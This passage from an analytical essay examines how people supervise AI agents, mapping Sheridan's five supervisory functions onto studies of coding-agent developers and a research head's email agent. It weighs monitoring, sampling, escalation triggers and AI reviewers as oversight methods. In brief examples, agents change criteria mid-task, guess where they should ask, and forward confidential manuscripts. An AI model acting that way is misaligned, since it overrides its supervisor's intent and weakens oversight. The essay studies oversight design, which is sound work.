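Park and colleagues then applied the seven stages to discussions on Reddit. They collected 41,757 posts from three developer forums, covering the three months to 17 August 2026, and filtered out posts without comments and irrelevant categories such as jokes and news. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then discarded posts unrelated to using AI for software work and marked passages in the remaining threads that matched any of the seven stages. The researchers ranked 4,390 threads by the number of marked passages and kept the top 103. One was mainly advertising, and the other 102 contained 12,912 comments.

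They read 30 of these threads closely, correcting the model's marks as they went, and ended up with 1,114 excerpts.

| Stage | Excerpts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 366 | 33% |
| Update assets | 230 | 21% |
| Plan | 204 | 18% |
| Teach | 127 | 11% |
| Wait | 74 | 7% |
| Monitor | 73 | 7% |
| Manual fix | 40 | 4% |

Review has five times as many excerpts as monitoring, but these counts don't measure how much time developers spend on each. A developer may watch an agent for an hour and write one sentence about it, while a clever way of organising review can start a fifty-comment argument. The 102 threads are also the top 2% for talk about supervision, and 70 of them come from a forum devoted to one product, Claude Code. The instructions for marking passages also included work that a developer had deliberately handed to another agent, so some of the 366 excerpts describe reviews that no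 person carried out.

The counts also cannot show whether seven is the right number of stages, because the model and the researchers used only those seven labels and had none for an eighth kind of work. The counts do agree with the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which developers rarely monitored and talked most about review.

Park and colleagues found three demands that recurred across the stages: keeping the agent's work in line with what the developer wanted, holding the code to a standard beyond merely working, and understanding code that the developer had not written. The first demand arises in almost every function. A developer states the intention in the plan, watches for an agent that changes the criteria as it goes, checks the finished work for additions nobody asked for, and corrects the agent in a new prompt. These corrections can also cause trouble, because over many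 of them the agent starts to build on its own earlier assumptions. A supervisor who leaves the first demand to review will therefore notice problems late.

### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues arrived at a shorter list from their 17 interviews. They describe four forms of oversight:

- control in advance, such as settings, standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions;
- joint planning, in which developer and agent draft and revise a plan together;
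- real-time monitoring, which includes pausing or stopping the agent;
- review afterwards, which includes correcting the result.

The researchers at first disagreed about whether control in advance and joint planning were one form or two. They kept them separate because a developer configures fixed controls in the first and actively steers the agent in the second. Both include planning and teaching in Sheridan's sense. Deciding that the agent must never delete a certain folder is planning, and adding the folder to a list that the agent's software enforces is teaching. The two forms differ mostly in how long the decision lasts.

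| Sheridan's function | Stages in Park and colleagues | Forms in Dhanorkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | plan | control in advance, joint planning |
| Teaching | plan (first instructions), teach (corrections) | control in advance, joint planning |
| Monitoring | monitor, wait, review | real-time monitoring, review afterwards |
| Intervening | part of monitor, teach, manual fix | real-time monitoring, review afterwards |
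| Learning | update assets | none |

None of the four forms is devoted to learning, probably because the interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after a run, and carrying a lesson from one run to the next falls between those stages. Developers still described plenty of learning. One called the instruction file the most important asset and was constantly improving it. Another had learned from a bad experience not to leave an agent entirely alone. Dhanorkar and colleagues say that their questions shaped the four forms, which they offer as a useful way to organise the findings and not as an exact picture.

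Both studies distinguish reviewing finished work from watching work in progress, although one used drawings and observation and the other used interviews. Adding review is therefore the best-supported change to Sheridan's list. However, the developers in both studies were experienced and had fairly small tasks, and a person whose agent runs for a week may need to monitor more than they did.

### The argument for supervising in advance

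Baum and colleagues go further and argue that supervisors of agents should put their effort somewhere else. They start from Sheridan's functions, placing planning and teaching before a run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning after it. They then argue that the middle part can't carry the weight it carries in a control room:

1. People use an agent so that it can act without them.
2. Checking every action defeats that purpose.
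3. Checking only totals, such as a weekly summary, is too coarse to prevent harm that builds up over many actions.
4. So no amount of watching, close or loose, is enough by itself.
5. Supervision therefore has to move to planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

Their example, the head of a research group with an email agent, is detailed enough to test each step.

Suppose the agent handles 40 emails an hour for eight hours, or 320 a day, and each would take her two minutes by hand, for a total of 10 hours and 40 minutes. Glancing at each email for 20 seconds would take her an hour and 47 minutes, and reading each one carefully for a minute would take 5 hours and 20 minutes. Even careful checking saves half the time, so it is too strong to say that checking everything "defeats the purpose". The better reason not to check everything is that people do it badly. After a few hundred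 harmless emails her checks would probably turn into glances, like those of the testers who approved most of the dangerous commands, and she would spend nearly two hours a day on checks that gave her little protection.

The claim also depends on the job. Routine emails are an unfavourable case because they are so quick to write that reading one carefully takes half the time the agent saves. When a task is slow to do but quick to check, such as a repair with a reliable test, most of the time saved remains.

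The claim that totals are too coarse fails in one of two cases that Baum and colleagues describe. In that case, the agent declines meetings on her behalf, each time for a good reason. Students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already taken the slots, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whom she is committed to supervising. A weekly table of refusals by type of correspondent would show this pattern, which can't be seen in any single email.

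Baum and colleagues could answer that she has to know what to count, and that she would learn nothing from a table of refusals by weekday. They do argue that somebody must set the standard before the agent starts, because watching the agent can't supply one. But she could recognise from the right table that she has neglected her students, even if she had never written down the commitment. Their own account of learning relies on this, because they expect that reviewing past runs will reveal commitments she never put into words.

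In the other case, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a fellow researcher has a plausible reason to see it. After half a dozen such emails, confidential work is circulating far more widely than she would allow. A weekly total would show this clearly, but too late, because she can't recall a manuscript the way she can offer a student another meeting. The claim holds here because of timing, and it applies to any harm the supervisor can't undo. Only a rule set in advance, such as never sending unpublished work without asking, would have helped.

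Three objections concern the ground between checking everything and checking totals.

The first is sampling. If she reads one email in 20, chosen at random, she reads 16 a day. If the agent mishandles 5% of emails, a day's sample has a 56% chance of including at least one mistake. If it mishandles 1%, the chance is 15% in a day and 55% in a five-day week, during which the agent mishandles about 16 emails. Sampling finds common faults with little reading but is slow to find rare ones. It would also miss the pattern of refusals, because every refusal in the sample would look reasonable.

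An agent can also escalate, handing a decision back to the supervisor when it is uncertain, the stakes are high or the situation is new. This isn't really an objection to the five functions, since Baum and colleagues include such triggers in what she writes down beforehand. But the agent has to notice that a trigger applies, and in the experiments on incomplete instructions, agents often guessed when they should have asked. Some triggers can work outside the agent. For example, the mail program could hold back any message with an attachment from a certain folder.

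AI reviewers are the hardest objection to answer. A second model could read all 320 emails without taking any of her time, so checking every action would no longer defeat the purpose. But the reviewer also has to know that she cares about students and unpublished work, so she would have to plan and teach twice. Baum and colleagues cite Kilov and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models judged ready-made ethical cases well but struggled to pick out morally relevant details from noisy material. An inbox is also noisy, and although newer models are probably better at this, even a perceptive reviewer can't infer a preference that appears nowhere in the emails. Agreement between models can also mislead. One of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when their answers matched, although both could have misread the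 prompt in the same way.

The objections weaken the fourth step, since a mixture of sampling, triggers and AI review can do more than either kind of watching alone. But they don't show that watching is sufficient, because each of these methods works only if she has first decided what matters. The last step is then an exaggeration if read literally, but Baum and colleagues don't make the literal claim. They say that supervision in advance extends monitoring and intervening without replacing them, and that the triggers connect the two by specifying when a person should step in. In their view, all five functions remain, but most of the effort goes into the beginning and the end.

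Baum and colleagues also recognize that a person could write good rules and sign off the records every week without changing what the agent does. Reading records is tiring, and they list as an open question how many a person can inspect before losing vigilance. They conclude that people should postpone high-risk uses of the available technology if it can't make an agent follow such rules or can't produce records a person can read.

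Some developers already work roughly as the argument recommends. One developer on Reddit described making plans good enough to leave agents running "for days without interruption". One of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed would treat the code as a black box, provided that people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured exactly what the designers wanted. That condition is demanding, and the experience of the participant who found the agent's guesses only in the finished work is a reason to doubt that many plans meet it.

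### What person and machine need from each other

An older criticism concerns dividing work between people and machines at all. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) argued that designers who ask which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine overlook how the two depend on each other. They mainly criticized the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, which runs from a person who does everything to a computer that ignores the person. They named supervisory control among the approaches that rely on such levels.

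Johnson and colleagues illustrate the point with a computer that finds options, selects one, waits for approval, acts, and reports back if asked. Their table lists who does what and what each side needs from the other. The person needs the computer's reasons and a sense of its confidence to approve an action sensibly. The computer needs information about the person's preferences and constraints to select well. Some needs are hard, such as approval, without which the action can't start. Others are soft because the work could continue without them but goes better with them, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain. They suspect that soft needs separate great teams from good ones.

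When a designer lets the computer select an option without being asked, the change appears on the scale only as more automation. The table of needs shows that the person can no longer direct the choice or see the alternatives.

The five functions name only the person's work, so joint planning fits them awkwardly. The agent also proposes, criticises and asks questions, and it becomes hard to say who did the planning. Johnson and colleagues point out that in the 1978 scheme the person starts every activity. An agent that notices a problem overnight and begins to repair it has no supervisor's plan to follow.

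The best reply is that the scale records how much the machine decides, while the functions name the work that somebody has to do around the machine, and the machine can help with that work. The scale was also less crude than its reputation. The original table had one column for the person and another for the computer, with arrows joining them, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that later writers condensed it into a list about the computer alone. Sheridan also disowned some of the uses people made of it. Canellas and Haga (2020), who criticise the levels used to classify automated cars, quote his 2018 remark that the scale's levels were never "a prescription for designing automation".

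The reply defends Sheridan, but a designer who works only from the names of the five functions could still forget to ask what each one requires of the agent. Applying Johnson and colleagues' method directly to the functions might give the following for a coding agent.

| Function | What the supervisor needs from the agent | What the agent needs from the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | what it found in the project, and where it is guessing | the purpose, the limits and what counts as success |
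| Teaching | questions about gaps and conflicts | answers, and a decision when two instructions conflict |
| Monitoring | a readable trace, and a warning when something unexpected happens | attention when it asks for it |
| Intervening | a stop that works, and an account of half-finished work | a clear new instruction, and notice of anything the supervisor has changed |
| Learning | records of past runs | lessons in a form that it will read next time |

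The right-hand column is easy to neglect. If the shop owner edits a file while the agent is working and doesn't mention it, the agent may overwrite the edit, and the owner will probably blame the agent. Johnson and colleagues argue from examples and report no experiment comparing designs, so we don't know how much such a table improves supervision.

### Who holds each function

In practice, the person using an AI agent often performs only some of the five functions. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had to ask another team to connect the agent. The developer had no say in which model it used and thought the other team had probably chosen the model. Others didn't know what happened to the data they gave the agent.

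The secretary agent would involve at least four parties if a university provided it. One plausible division looks like this.

| Function | Model's developer | University | Head of the group | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | general prohibitions | which data and tools the agent may use | purposes, limits, when to consult her | proposing or criticising plans |
| Teaching | training the model to follow instructions | settings and standing instructions | prompts and her own rules | passing instructions on |
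| Monitoring | signs of misuse across customers | security logs | samples and escalated emails | reading every email |
| Intervening | withdrawing a faulty version | disabling the account | stopping, redirecting, taking over | blocking a message |
| Learning | patterns across customers | incidents across departments | her own past runs | notes for later runs |

Every cell of the table is filled, but nobody in it is looking for neglected students. The developer and the university don't know that she cares about these students, the other agents know only if she has told them, and every refusal in the samples she sees looks reasonable. A student, who isn't a supervisor, may be the first to notice the neglect. Baum and colleagues want the people affected to have a say when a supervisor examines past runs, and the example shows why that is useful as well as fair.

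Dividing the functions among several people can also break the connections between them. In Sheridan and Hennessy's cycle, learning leads back to planning, which is easy when one person does both. If the head of the group discovers the problem with students and changes only her own rules, every other group in the university still has it unless somebody tells whoever writes the standing instructions. Decisions made outside the group reach her more reliably. Baum and colleagues note that an employer's data policy or a funder's confidentiality clause may limit what she can write, so her plan partly repeats other people's decisions.

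The European Union's AI Act divides some of this work between the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that deploys it. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which may well not include a secretary agent, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must assign people with the necessary skills to do so. In terms of the five functions, the provider must make monitoring and intervening possible, and the deployer must find someone to do them. Baum and colleagues would have the deployer do the detailed planning too. They note, however, that a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on a provider's duties, and nobody yet knows whether writing a detailed set of rules for an agent could count as such a modification.

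Performing a function is separate from answering for the result. Baum and colleagues distinguish three cases involving one supervisor. If the head of the group wrote careless rules or never looked at what the agent did, she is at fault. If she wrote the rules and checked the agent's work conscientiously but the agent ignored the rules, the provider has to answer for the result. If her rules were reasonable and a confidential draft still leaked in a way nobody had foreseen, she owes the collaborator an explanation, though not necessarily an admission of blame.

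Philosophers disagree about the last case. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for harm that reflects their judgement, and only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against it. Nobody has that opportunity when they can't foresee the danger. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that the supervisor had an earlier opportunity, when she could take precautions against that type of harm. On this view planning makes her answerable, even if she did it well. The provider may also owe a full explanation for the leak, since Baum and colleagues hold that one party's responsibility doesn't reduce another's. Their account leaves out arrangements in which several people, or several agents acting together, share the work, so it doesn't yet cover the university's table.

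Developers already hand some of these functions to other agents. In the Reddit threads that Park and colleagues studied, one developer had agents watch for others that were stuck. Another had models from different companies check each other's work, reasoning that each has its own blind spots. A third ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and unnecessary complexity, because a single review of everything tended to produce generic advice. Some kept a person as the last check. One built a relay that passes messages between Claude and Codex, but freezes and alerts the developer if anything odd happens.

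Developers did some work themselves, either because a small edit was quicker to make than to describe or because they wanted to keep understanding the code. They also did much of the planning. Anyone who has other agents check the work has to decide beforehand what those agents should look for, what should happen when they find it, and when the corrections should stop. A developer can ask an agent to draft these decisions, but then has to judge whether the draft is good enough.
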